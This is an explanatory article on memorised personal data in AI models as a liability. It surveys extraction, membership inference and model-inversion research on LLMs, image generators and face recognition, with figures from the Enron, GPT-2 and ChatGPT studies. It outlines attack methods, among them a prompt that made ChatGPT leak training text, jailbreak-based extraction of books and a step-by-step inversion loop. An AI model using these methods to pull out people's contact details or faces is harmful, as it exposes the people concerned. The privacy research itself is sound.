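# Memorised personal data in trained AI models as a liability to minimise

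## What is memorised personal data, and why call it a liability?

Memorised personal data is information about identifiable people that someone can recover from a machine-learning model trained on it. Such models include image generators, speech systems and the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots. Developers train them on very large collections of text, pictures and recordings, much of it copied from the web, including names, addresses, medical stories, holiday photographs and voices. Most of this material leaves only a faint statistical trace in the finished model, but some of it can be recovered.

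Computer scientists were measuring memorisation by 2018, and data protection regulators have since disagreed about its implications. One proposal, borrowed from database security, treats the personal data inside a model as a liability, like old customer records that could be stolen, and advises developers to hold as little of it as they can. Whether the comparison works depends on what a model stores, how much of it leaks and who bears the consequences when it does.

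### How a model comes to hold a phone number

An LLM is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed recipe for computing with them. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. For example, a model trained on fairy tales will probably rank "time" first after "once upon a" (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024, *The Files are in the Computer*). A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

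Training sets the parameters. The training program feeds in a batch of real text and measures how little probability the model gave to the tokens that in fact came next. This measure is the loss. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that makes the loss smaller. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, give the rule, which in simplified notation reads:

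θ_new = θ_old − η · (1/m) · Σ ∇L

Here θ stands for the parameters, m for the number of examples in the batch, ∇L for the slope of the loss on one example, and η for the size of the step. Most of what lowers the loss is general, such as grammar, which helps on nearly every page. But no knowledge of English predicts the digits of a phone number after "call me on", so training can lower the loss there only by making those particular digits more likely after that particular lead-in.

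Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, a study of copyright law, stress that a model "stores" information from its training data spread across its weights, and that even its makers usually cannot say where. They use "memorisation" to mean a probability distribution so sharply peaked that one continuation dominates, like a loaded die that lands on three 95 per cent of the time. If a model gives 95 per cent probability to each correct digit in the last six of a phone number, once it has the digits before, it will produce all six correctly about 74 per cent of the time, compared with once in a million for a random guess.

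Carlini, Liu and colleagues showed that even a small network can memorise a number from a single sentence in its training data. They added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a network of about 600,000 parameters on the text. Given the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, the network supplied the rest. Overtraining does not explain this, because they stopped training when the network predicted unseen text best. In a related test, they planted a random nine-digit number, and the network gave it about 15 times the probability of the next most likely number, which differed by one digit. The experiment proves that memorisation can happen, but it provides little evidence of how often it happens in a chatbot, because the network was tiny and of an older design, and the planted sentence looked nothing like the news around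 it.

Language models have enough capacity to memorise personal details. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that GPT-type models can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter of information about their specific training data, as distinct from general knowledge of how such data behaves. Six random digits take about 20 bits, which five or six parameters could hold. The largest model they trained, with 1.5 billion parameters, would have room for about 675 megabytes. Modern training collections are far bigger, so a model can memorise only part of them, and it memorises some examples more readily than others. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that memorisation increases with the size of the model, the number of times an example repeats and the length of the prompt.

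### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

A model memorises particular training examples, or facts from them, when it stores them in a way that lets someone recover them. Cooper and Grimmelmann, who write about copyright, use a stricter test that requires a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of a training example. That test suits novels and newspaper articles but works less well for personal data, because a phone number is a trivial portion of a web page and may still be the only portion that matters to its owner.

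Extraction means recovering training data from a model, either through its outputs or directly from its parameters. Regurgitation means that a model reproduces training data in ordinary use, without an attack. Cooper and Grimmelmann use the term more broadly, for every near-exact reproduction, whatever the user intended. The narrower sense is more useful for privacy because leaks that require a skilled attacker call for different precautions from leaks that any customer can trigger by accident.

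Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. It reveals no new text, but membership alone can be sensitive if the training data came from, say, the patients of an addiction clinic.

All of these concern the model, which is only one part of a product such as ChatGPT. The company that runs the product can put filters around the model, and Lemley and Cooper note that users may therefore never see memorised output. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can run it without those filters.

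### What the law counts as personal data

Personal data is a broad legal term. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart define it as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The person need not be identifiable from the information alone. *Key data protection concepts*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells organisations to consider all the means that they or anybody else are reasonably likely to use to identify the person. The information also doesn't have to be secret. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) cites the EU's highest court for the view that the term covers opinions as well as facts and reaches well beyond sensitive or private matters. The paper adds that personal data remains protected after it is published.

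Most experiments on memorisation count a narrower category, "personally identifiable information" (PII), which in practice tends to mean strings that a program can find by their format. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, for instance, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched web text for passages with an email address, a phone number and exactly one person's name. That search would miss a remark that the pharmacist in a certain village went bankrupt after her divorce, which is still personal data if the neighbours can tell who she is. In its response to a consultation on generative AI, the ICO (2024) warned developers against building their compliance around PII, and rejected the defence that they had processed personal data only incidentally. A count of leaked phone numbers is therefore at best a lower bound on the personal data in a model.

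Biometric data is a type of personal data. Under the ICO's guidance, information is biometric data if it relates to a person's body or behaviour, has been processed with specific technology, and can uniquely identify that person. An ordinary photograph usually fails the second condition, but it is still personal data if the people in it are recognisable. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, applies that rule even to a photo booth at a staff event. *Recital 51 UK GDPR*, an explanatory part of the law reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, counts photographs as biometric data only when a specific technical process allows unique identification. A holiday photo of recognisable people in a training set is therefore personal data, and the measurements that face-recognition software takes from it are biometric data. The law's extra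 protection for "special category" data covers biometric data only when it is used, or intended to be used, to identify a person uniquely.

### Four ways to the same phone number

An invented physiotherapist, Marit Oldroyd, ends her emails with her name, her clinic's name, her email address (marit.oldroyd@harrowlane.example) and her mobile number. A stranger gets these details, and a chatbot was somehow involved. This could have happened in at least four ways.

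The model may have recited Marit's signature from training. She posted to a public mailing list for years, every post ended with the same lines, and the archive went into the training data. If so, the digits came from the model's parameters, which is memorisation in the proper sense. Changing the training data or the model would deal with it.

The model may also have guessed Marit's email address. Plenty of clinics build addresses from first name, surname and domain, and a model can learn that pattern. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) notes that a model can reproduce a sequence perfectly from such a template even if the sequence never appeared in training. Luo and colleagues tested this by prompting multilingual models of up to 13 billion parameters with a person's name. The few correct email addresses mostly followed name-based formats, about 80 per cent of them at Gmail, and the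 models could also complete addresses absent from their training data when the prompt gave enough away. They almost never produced a correct phone number. Marit's number is therefore much better evidence of memorisation than her email address, though even a correct number can be misleading. When Luo and colleagues prompted the models with the text preceding a number, many of the correct answers followed text that already contained a fax number or extension only one or two digits different. Marit gets the unwanted email whether the model memorised her address or guessed it, but deleting her signature from the training data would not have prevented a guess.

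A third possibility is that the chatbot looked her up. With a search tool, it can open the clinic's website and copy the contact page even if the model's parameters hold nothing about her. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, describe how ChatGPT's research feature found the name of somebody's cat in a comment in a web page's code, the sort of detail websites ask for when a user forgets a password. Any remedy would have to change the page or the search tool.

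Finally, the details may have leaked from stored chats. A patient pasted Marit's email into a chatbot to get help with a reply, the provider kept the conversation, and an outsider got into the logs. Mireshghallah and Li cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which in January 2025 left open a database with over a million lines of logs, including chat histories. This is an ordinary data breach, and it would have happened even if the model had memorised nothing. A model can still memorise the stored chat later, because providers train on conversations. Mireshghallah and Li found that by the autumn of 2025 all the major providers did so unless users opted out.

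### The liability argument

The idea of data as a liability predates chatbots. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, set it out for CNN on 1 March 2016, after a year of large data thefts from companies and governments. Organisations kept everything because storage was cheap and any record might prove valuable one day. In *Data Is a Toxic Asset, So Why Not Throw It Out?*, Schneier (2016) argued that they had overlooked the risks, since the records are intimate, many parties want them, and a skilled and well-funded attacker will always get in. A breach then hurts the holder's profits and share price and brings embarrassment and lawsuits; the telecoms company TalkTalk lost £60 million and over 100,000 customers. Research was also beginning to show that extra data brings diminishing returns in uses such as personalised advertising. Schneier concluded that "there's no better security than deleting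 the data", but he acknowledged that deletion can reduce revenue. The dating site Ashley Madison could have erased its customers' identities after taking payment, but it could not then have charged them every month.

Carried over to models, the argument runs like this:

1. A model trained on personal data stores some of it, and stored data can leak.
2. When it leaks, whoever holds the model bears costs.
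3. The details of particular people add little to what the model can do.
4. So developers should hold less, by collecting less, by removing personal data before training or by removing it from the model afterwards.

Schneier was thinking of files on servers, and each of these steps can be disputed when the data is stored in a model's parameters instead.

Some data protection authorities, including those of Hamburg and Denmark, deny that an LLM contains personal data. Nolte and colleagues reject this position. Others accept that models memorise data but doubt that it matters much. Mireshghallah and Li consider verbatim repetition of data from the main phase of training an overrated threat. They classified 1,322 privacy papers, found that 48.4 per cent deal with leakage from training data, and regard this as a misallocation of research effort. But they think the danger is real in fine-tuning,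 the later training on smaller datasets that often include users' own data.

The harm is uncertain too. Someone who questions a model gets fragments mixed with inventions and has to check which are which, whereas a thief with a stolen database has every row, labelled. The harm may also fall on Marit, who receives the unwanted calls and cannot show where the caller got her number. Schneier wanted the law to make executives personally liable, which suggests that he did not expect them to face the consequences otherwise. A law firm responded to his essay in Mondaq's *Is Data Really a Toxic Asset?*, calling the label sensational and alarmist.

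Advertising may be a poor guide to the value of the data. Nolte and colleagues observe that without memorisation an LLM could not tell anyone that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and they cite research suggesting that a model must memorise some data to generalise. Many of the facts people ask chatbots for are about people. Training seems not to need Marit's mobile number, but it may need the pages that contain it. Generative AI developers told the ICO that they need so much data that they cannot train their models without web scraping. Many respondents from the creative industries answered that developers could license data from publishers instead.

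Deletion is harder than in Schneier's case, because a model has no separate record for Marit that could be erased like a customer's file. Filtering before training requires recognising everything the law counts as personal data, and removing the data afterwards requires changing parameters that also serve other purposes. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model. Even after a perfect deletion, a stranger could still guess Marit's email address from her name or find it on the clinic's website.

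## How much personal data can be extracted from language models?

The amount depends most on how often a detail appeared in the training data. In a 2026 experiment on older open models, researchers recovered about one in four email addresses that appeared in the training data at least 50 times, and about one in 600 of those that appeared once. Other studies report rates well above and below these because they use different models, give the attacker different amounts of help and use different criteria for which correct answers count as memorised.

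### Repetition, size and context

In a 2022 study, Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation increases log-linearly with repetition, model size and prompt length. Multiplying one of these factors by ten adds about the same amount of memorisation whether the factor rises from 1 to 10 or from 10 to 100. The pattern was less regular when they compared models from different families.

In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) measured how repetition affects the extraction of real contact details. They tested seven open models with 70 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the same data, which includes a public archive of emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. They prompted the models 315,000 times in 63 runs and checked every email address in the output against the Enron addresses in the training data.

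| Times an address appears in the training data | Addresses in the group | Recovered at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

As appearances increase, the extraction rate barely changes at first and then climbs steeply. Phone numbers follow the same pattern, from 1.4 per cent for those that appeared once to 26.3 per cent for those that appeared 46 times or more. An address in a signature can reach the top group because every message and quoted reply copies it. Marit Oldroyd's mailing-list signature would probably put her address in that group.

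A language model can memorise text whose repeats are all on one page of its training data. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) studied GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. One page of that text listed certain web links repeatedly. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, reproduced every link tested that appeared at least 33 times on the page, but none that appeared 17 times or fewer. The smallest version, given the same prompt, reproduced none of the links.

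Larger models tend to leak more personal data, even when the training data is the same. The Pythia models in the Enron experiment share their training data, its order and their basic design. The model with 160 million parameters produced 6 real addresses per run, while the one with 1.4 billion, about nine times larger, produced 263, or about 40 times as many. However, *Shared Path* (2025), a study of multilingual models, found lower memorisation in the largest version of mT5.

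*Shared Path* also compared prompts of 35, 85 and 135 tokens, and the longer ones generally extracted more memorised text. Small changes in wording can also have large effects. When Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening digits of pi, it reproduced the first 25 digits correctly, but it reproduced the first 799 when they added that the number was pi. A failed extraction attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model has not memorised something.

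### Extraction as a matter of probability

Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a phone number on one attempt and not on the next. If a model gives each correct digit of a ten-digit number a probability of one half, it will produce the whole number about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5^10 = 1/1,024). A researcher who tries once will almost certainly miss a number that an attacker could extract by repeating the prompt.

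If q is the probability that a string comes out on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it comes out at least once in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a string appears on average once in 1,000 samples, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, chance of extracting it at least once. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, reaching a probability p of at least one success takes n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q) attempts. For this string, that is 693 attempts for an even chance and 4,603 for a 99 per cent chance. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure, which comes from earlier work by Hayes and colleagues. The measure treats memorisation as a matter of degree, based on how many queries are needed to extract a string.

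The 63 per cent is the chance that the right number appears somewhere among the 1,000 answers. The attacker still has to recognise it.

Results also depend on what the attacker already knows. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes discoverable from extractable memorisation. Researchers measure discoverable memorisation by prompting a model with the exact text that came before the target in training. Extractable memorisation covers only what someone without the training data can recover. Earlier studies had found that many LLMs discoverably memorise roughly 1 per cent of their training data, while the best-known real attack, on GPT-2, had verifiably recovered about 0.00001 per cent of that model's training data.

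### The attacks on GPT-2 and ChatGPT

In the GPT-2 attack, Carlini and colleagues had the model generate large amounts of text, in some cases after short snippets from the web, without targeting any particular person. They then used membership inference to filter the output, looking for passages to which GPT-2 gave a suspiciously high probability, for example compared with the probability from a smaller model or with how far a file-compression program could shrink them. They picked 1,800 candidates, and OpenAI's researchers checked them against the training data.

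The check confirmed 604 memorised passages. Most were harmless, such as news reports, error logs and software licences, but 46 non-news passages named individuals and 32 passages contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. One passage gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. Another contained the usernames of six people in an online chat that appeared in a single training document. Some of the text had since disappeared from the web pages it came from, but the model could still reproduce it.

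GPT-2 also joined unrelated fragments. One output described the real murder of a woman in 2013 but said the killer was someone who had died in a nightclub shooting in 2016. An attacker could not have told from the text alone which part was true.

Nasr and colleagues suspected that such attacks recovered much more than anyone could confirm by hand. They repeated the method on nine open models with public training data, generated a billion tokens from each, and used a program to find runs of at least 50 tokens that matched the training data exactly. Copied text made up between 0.16 and 1.4 per cent of the output, and each model yielded hundreds of thousands or millions of distinct copied 50-token sequences. The figure for GPT-2 had been tiny mostly because matches were hard to check.

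ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, at first seemed to reveal almost no training data, with only 0.02 per cent of its output matching known web text. Nasr and colleagues then found a type of prompt that made it stop replying conversationally and produce text like a raw language model. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct training passages. OpenAI's training data is secret, so they matched the output against nine terabytes of public web text. That method undercounts. When they searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 on the web, only 70 of which were in their collection.

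They also checked 15,000 of the outputs for personal details, and 16.9 per cent contained details that matched the web text. Those details belonged to only dozens of people, and the attackers could not choose whose details they extracted. One person's email signature came out with their contact details, much as Marit's might.

The attack worked only on that model. Nasr and colleagues reported it to OpenAI in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing, so their figures don't show what ChatGPT would reveal now. They do show that training the model to act as a helpful assistant had hidden memorised text without removing it.

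Attackers can also combine methods. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, 2024) extracted up to twice as much data by pooling the results of different prompts, model sizes and stages of training.

### Real details among invented ones

An attacker may need to know very little to extract personal data. In an experiment with Enron emails, Makhlouf and colleagues sent GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, 5,000 prompts that each consisted of an email header with every field left blank. Over three runs, the replies contained an average of 374 distinct addresses from the Enron emails in the model's training data. Prompts with the opening words of real training emails produced only slightly more, 413. The real text made a bigger difference for phone numbers, raising the count from 76 to 180.

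Those 374 addresses were among 4,963 distinct strings that GPT-J produced in the format of an email address, so only 7.5 per cent were verifiably real. The share was much lower when Makhlouf and colleagues prompted GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, with sentences that lead up to a contact address. Of 1,632 address-like strings, 27 matched the training data. An earlier study with the same model and prompts had reported 245 addresses without this check. Studies that count every address-like string can therefore overstate leakage many times over. The stricter count understates it, because a real address from some other part of the training data counts as unverified.

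An attacker without the training data cannot run this check. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) tested whether membership inference can replace it. The paper gave GPT-Neo the first 50 tokens of 1,000 passages that each appear once in its training data. For each passage, the model generated 20 versions of the next 50 tokens, and a scoring method picked one. Picking the version the model gave the highest probability was exactly right 50.8 per cent of the time. The best of ten more elaborate methods was exactly right 51.0 per cent of the time.

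About half of the attacker's best guesses were wrong, on a benchmark of passages chosen to be fairly easy to extract. The attack did better on larger models, reaching 71 per cent on GPT-J.

Membership inference was more useful for filtering out wrong guesses. At a threshold that let through 5 per cent of the wrong guesses, the best method kept 41 per cent of the right ones. Right and wrong guesses were about equally common, so roughly nine in ten of those it kept would be right, but the attacker would lose most of the right guesses. The method also needs the probability of each token, which an ordinary chat window does not show.

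Al Sahili and colleagues found far higher rates for rare details after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two small, more recent models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, on a set of Enron emails that included 1,000 phone numbers appearing once each. When prompted with the text before each number, the Llama model reproduced 33.5 per cent of the numbers and the Qwen model 44.8 per cent. For numbers that appeared five times, the rates were 73.6 and 94.4 per cent. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' emails should probably worry more about these results than about the one-in-600 figure.

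### Memorised or guessed?

Luo and colleagues argued in January 2026 that memorisation explains little of the reported leakage of personal details. In their tests, models guessed email addresses from names. They proposed counting a correct answer as memorised only if the prompt did not already contain most of it.

To apply this rule, they score the overlap between prompt and answer as the length of the longest string of characters the two share, divided by the length of the answer. For an email address, they score the part before the @ sign and the domain separately, leave out endings such as ".com", and average the two scores, weighted by length. A prompt consisting only of the name Marit Oldroyd contains all 12 letters of the first part of her address and at most 2 consecutive letters of the 10 in the domain, "harrowlane", so the overlap is (12 × 1 + 10 × 0.2) / 22, or 0.64. Adding the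 clinic's name raises it to 1. Her mobile number has an overlap of zero with both prompts.

Luo and colleagues then tested mGPT, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, on web text from its training data in 32 languages. They gave it the 100 tokens before each address or phone number and took the model's most likely continuation. The model got 527 addresses right, about 1.1 per cent, and 118 phone numbers, about 0.2 per cent. The overlap averaged 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. The model got almost no addresses right when the overlap was below 0.5.

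A control test used nearly 17,000 examples with details that did not appear in the training data. At each level of overlap, the success rate was almost the same as for details that did appear. A study without such a control may be measuring how guessable addresses are rather than memorisation.

Two further tests gave similar results. When Luo and colleagues asked the 13-billion-parameter model for lists of email addresses or phone numbers without naming anybody, only about 0.3 per cent of its output was real, and the real addresses were often generic ones beginning with "info" or "service". In the other test, eight membership inference methods did little better than chance at telling whether a passage containing an email address came from the training data.

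The critique fits some of the Enron results better than others. A blank header contains no name, employer or digits, yet GPT-J still produced 374 real addresses from it. Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have built some of them from a pattern such as "firstname.surname@enron.com". An address built this way from a common name will sometimes belong to a real employee. A similar objection applies to phone numbers, since numbers in one office often share their first six digits.

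But guessing does not easily explain the effect of repetition. A guess is not obviously more likely to match an address that appears 60 times than one that appears twice, yet the models recovered addresses in the most repeated group about 80 times as often as those that appeared two or three times. Addresses that appeared at least 14 times made up 83 per cent of those recovered. Most of the recovered addresses were therefore probably memorised, though the few that appeared once may well have been lucky guesses.

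The choice of data may explain much of the disagreement. Luo and colleagues drew their addresses from general web pages, where most people's details probably appear only a few times. When they repeated the test with GPT-J and the Enron emails, the model got 333 addresses right, and the overlap averaged 0.77 for these and 0.55 for the rest. That gap is much narrower than in the multilingual test, which suggests that clues in the prompt contributed less to the correct answers.

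Three of the same researchers returned to the question in a March 2026 study of diffusion language models. They fine-tuned a conventional model with 1.1 billion parameters on Enron emails and removed any prompt that contained another email address. Of 3,000 addresses, 213 had at least an even chance of being extracted within 10,000 attempts, compared with 5 of 3,000 phone numbers. This difference is expected under the critique, because the filter did not remove people's names, and a name helps a model guess an email address but not a phone number. The phone result is also hard to reconcile with the 33.5 and 44.8 per cent that Al Sahili and colleagues found after fine-tuning on the same archive. The two teams used different base models and prompts, and these two experiments are not enough to establish a general rate for fine-tuned models.

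The March study mainly examined diffusion language models, a newer design that seems to leak less. These models start with a row of blanks and can fill in several at each step, instead of writing one token after another. When the two kinds of model had the same size, training data and fine-tuning, an attacker could extract 16 addresses from the diffusion model and 213 from the conventional one. Luo and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed order of filling, filling fewer blanks at each step never reduces the chance of an exact copy, provided that extra correct context never makes the next token harder to predict. LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, went from 9 addresses when it filled all the blanks at once to 179 when it filled them one at a time.

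Translating the prompt is another way to test whether a model has memorised personal data or is guessing it. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) took English web passages that lead up to an email address, phone number or Twitter handle and translated them into French, Italian, Spanish and German. Given the English text, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters reproduced 329 of 4,695 email addresses and 388 of 3,000 phone numbers. Given the French translation, it reproduced 195 and 111. For GPT-J, which was trained mostly on English, the counts fell from 726 to 121 for email addresses and from 495 to 18 for phone numbers. Web searches for a sample of the translations found no copies, so the models had probably not learned the translated passages directly.

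Names usually stay the same in translation, which may be why addresses carried over better than phone numbers. When Nazare and colleagues reworded the passages in English, the number of correct addresses fell to between a quarter and a third. The rewording kept the general meaning but changed the order of people and organisations. If the models had been working only from names, the rewording should have made much less difference. This suggests they had memorised some of these details together with the exact words around them. But for the Llama and Qwen models in this study, nobody outside the companies has confirmed that the English passages were in the training data.

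### What carries over to current chatbots

Apart from the 2023 attack on ChatGPT, these measurements of personal data come from models with at most 13 billion parameters, several of which date from 2021 or earlier. Researchers keep using these models because the training data is public, so they can check whether an address is real. The companies behind the leading chatbots keep their training data secret.

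The effect of repetition is the finding most likely to hold for larger models, since it has appeared in small and large models, in web links and in real contact details. The absolute extraction rates are much less likely to carry over to other models. Nasr and colleagues extracted about 13 times as many distinct passages from Mistral 7B as from Falcon 7B, which has the same number of parameters, although part of the gap may come from the web text they used for checking. They also found more leakage from models trained for longer than is efficient for their size. Developers do this because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run, and by 2023 it was already common for large models. Cleaner training data and output filters may, however, reduce leakage.

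Current production models can still reproduce training text. The diffusion study by Luo and colleagues describes work from early 2026 in which Ahmed and colleagues extracted long, nearly word-for-word stretches of copyrighted books from production models, using particular prompts that included jailbreaks designed to get around the models' safeguards. Popular books are easy to extract because copies and quotations of them appear all over the web. The result doesn't include a rate for phone numbers, but together with the Enron figures it suggests that a current chatbot is more likely to reveal Marit's signature, repeated through years of archived posts, than a home address that appeared on one page.

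## Can faces and voices be recovered from models?

Researchers have recovered near-exact copies of photographs from image generators and recognisable faces from face-recognition models. The evidence on voices is much thinner.

The harm depends on what is recovered from the model. It may be a copy of a particular training photograph or a likeness, meaning a new image of a recognisable person. Either might pass a biometric check, in which software accepts the image as that person. But some images that a face-recognition model confidently labels with a name don't look like anyone to a human viewer.

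### Copies of training photographs

Most research on image generators concerns diffusion models. In training, a program mixes a photograph x with random noise ε, and the model tries to predict the noise. In simplified notation, the noisy image and the loss are:

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

L = ‖ε − f(x′)‖²

Here f is the model, and a sets how much of the photograph remains, from all of it at 1 to none at 0. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time, guided by the user's prompt. If one photograph appears hundreds of times with the same caption, the model can lower its loss by learning to turn noise into that photograph when given that caption.

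Some of the researchers who later attacked ChatGPT tested this on Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open-weight generator with 890 million parameters and 160 million training images. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. A generator normally produces a different picture each time, so they treated a result as suspicious if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical. They then measured how far each suspicious picture x was from a training image y:

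distance = √( Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² / d )

The sum runs over all d pixel values, each scaled from 0 to 1. A distance of up to 0.15 counted as a copy. For comparison, a picture saved as a medium-quality JPEG is at a distance of about 0.02 from the original. This test found 94 copies, and inspection by eye raised the total to 109.

The 94 extracted images amount to about one for every 3,700 captions, even though the search covered only the images most likely to be memorised. A recognisable person was the main subject of 58 per cent of them. One was the Wikipedia portrait of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, which the model reproduced when given only her name. The attacker needed no access to the model's parameters, but had to know or guess captions from the training data.

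Images don't always have to be heavily duplicated to be extracted. Nasr and colleagues also tested Imagen, a Google model that was not public, and extracted 23 of its 1,000 most-duplicated training images. They then tried the 500 images that differed most from the rest of its training data and recovered three, each of which appeared only once. The same approach recovered none of 10,000 unusual images from Stable Diffusion. Imagen had more parameters, a smaller training set and longer training than Stable Diffusion, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

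### What newer generators reproduce

Much of the recent research still uses Stable Diffusion v1.4, a model from 2022. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) explains that it is the only model with a comprehensive public list of prompts that trigger copies. The paper adds that developers of later diffusion models curated and deduplicated their training data more carefully, which reduced memorisation.

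Deduplicating training data misses some copies. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney v4. Some were "template" copies, which reproduce most of a training image but vary part of it. These appeared even in models trained on deduplicated data.

Some of the template copies may come from online shops. In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) repeatedly added noise to an image and had Stable Diffusion v1.4 remove it, feeding each result into the next round. The image eventually became a furnished room and stayed that way for more than 2,000 rounds. A reverse image search led to shops that paste different artworks onto the same photograph of a room. The method also recovered stock photographs and watermarks.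 It needs no captions or prompts, but the attacker must control the individual steps of image generation, which ordinary websites rarely allow.

Models built on an open-weight generator can inherit its memorised images. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) describes a statistical test for memorisation and applies it to 61 suspected images. The test confirmed 36 as memorised by Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 30 by Realistic Vision 5.1, a fine-tuned descendant, including 29 memorised by both. It flagged none of the 300 control images.

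Fine-tuning also trains a model on new photographs. Hobbyists share personalised image generators online, and some publish the captions they used. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) considers an attacker who downloads such a model and its base model, then tries to recover the photographs used for fine-tuning. By default, it assumes the attacker knows the captions.

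Some newer image generators are autoregressive models, which build a picture from tokens, much as an LLM builds a sentence, rather than relying mainly on diffusion. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) extracted hundreds of training images from one such model. They first ran complete training images through each model they tested to find 5,000 likely candidates, then supplied the beginning of each candidate and had the model complete it.

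| Model | What the attacker supplied | Images tried | Copies recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Captions of duplicated images | 350,000 | 94 |
| Imagen | Captions of duplicated images | 1,000 | 23 |
| VAR-d30 | Part of each image | 5,000 | 698 |
| RAR-XXL | Part of each image | 5,000 | 36 |
| MAR-H | Part of each image | 5,000 | 5 |

The last three rows measure discoverable memorisation, because the attacker already had the photographs. They also provide little evidence about faces, since the training set was ImageNet, a general collection of labelled pictures. VAR-d30 was the largest model tested, with 2.1 billion parameters, and smaller versions of all three designs produced no copies. MAR-H includes a small diffusion component, which may help explain its low count.

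### A likeness from a name

When Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced an unmistakable picture of him. They did not count it as memorised, because its distance from the closest training images was above 0.3. They acknowledged that recognisable new pictures of real people could still harm privacy.

Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *NAMESAKES*, measured how often a name alone produces the right face. They took 1,269 people with Wikipedia pages, from celebrities to obscure figures, and generated four pictures of each with four models from the SDXL and Flux families. A face-recognition program turned every face into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar faces. With each embedding e scaled to length 1, the likeness score is the average match with a real photograph of the person:

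s = (1/k) · Σ eᵢ · e_real

Here k is the number of generated pictures. The score rose with a person's fame in all four models. The SDXL models generally reproduced faces better than the Flux models. For the actor Casey Wilson, for example, SDXL scored above 0.37 and Flux below 0.07. Users have speculated that Flux's developers removed names from the training captions.

The study also looked for a way to detect a memorised face without a photograph of the person. If a model knows a face, its pictures should resemble one another, whereas an unfamiliar name should give a different stranger each time. The spread of the pictures is:

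δ = (1/k) · Σ ‖eᵢ − ē‖² = 1 − ‖ē‖²

where ē is the average embedding. Alper and colleagues combined this with a measure of how much the faces resemble those generated for other names. For the more famous half of the people, the two measures could tell real names from invented ones such as "Jolie Fuster" with 90 per cent accuracy on the basic SDXL model. For the least famous tenth, they did little better than chance on any of the models.

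A generator given the name Marit Oldroyd would therefore probably produce an invented face that fits her name. This is reassuring about her privacy, though someone might still mistake the invented woman for her. The likeness scores agreed with human judgements much better for white faces than for Black or Asian ones, so a low score is less reliable evidence that a model has not memorised a Black or Asian person's face.

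### Model inversion

A face-recognition classifier takes a photograph and gives a score for each person it knows. Model inversion uses those scores to search for a face:

1. Start with a blank image and choose a name.
2. Get the model's score for that name.
3. Work out how a small change to each pixel would affect the score.
4. Change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeat until it stops rising.

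Unlike training, inversion leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the picture:

x_new = x_old − λ · ∇(1 − s(x_old))

Here s is the score for the chosen name and λ is the size of the step.

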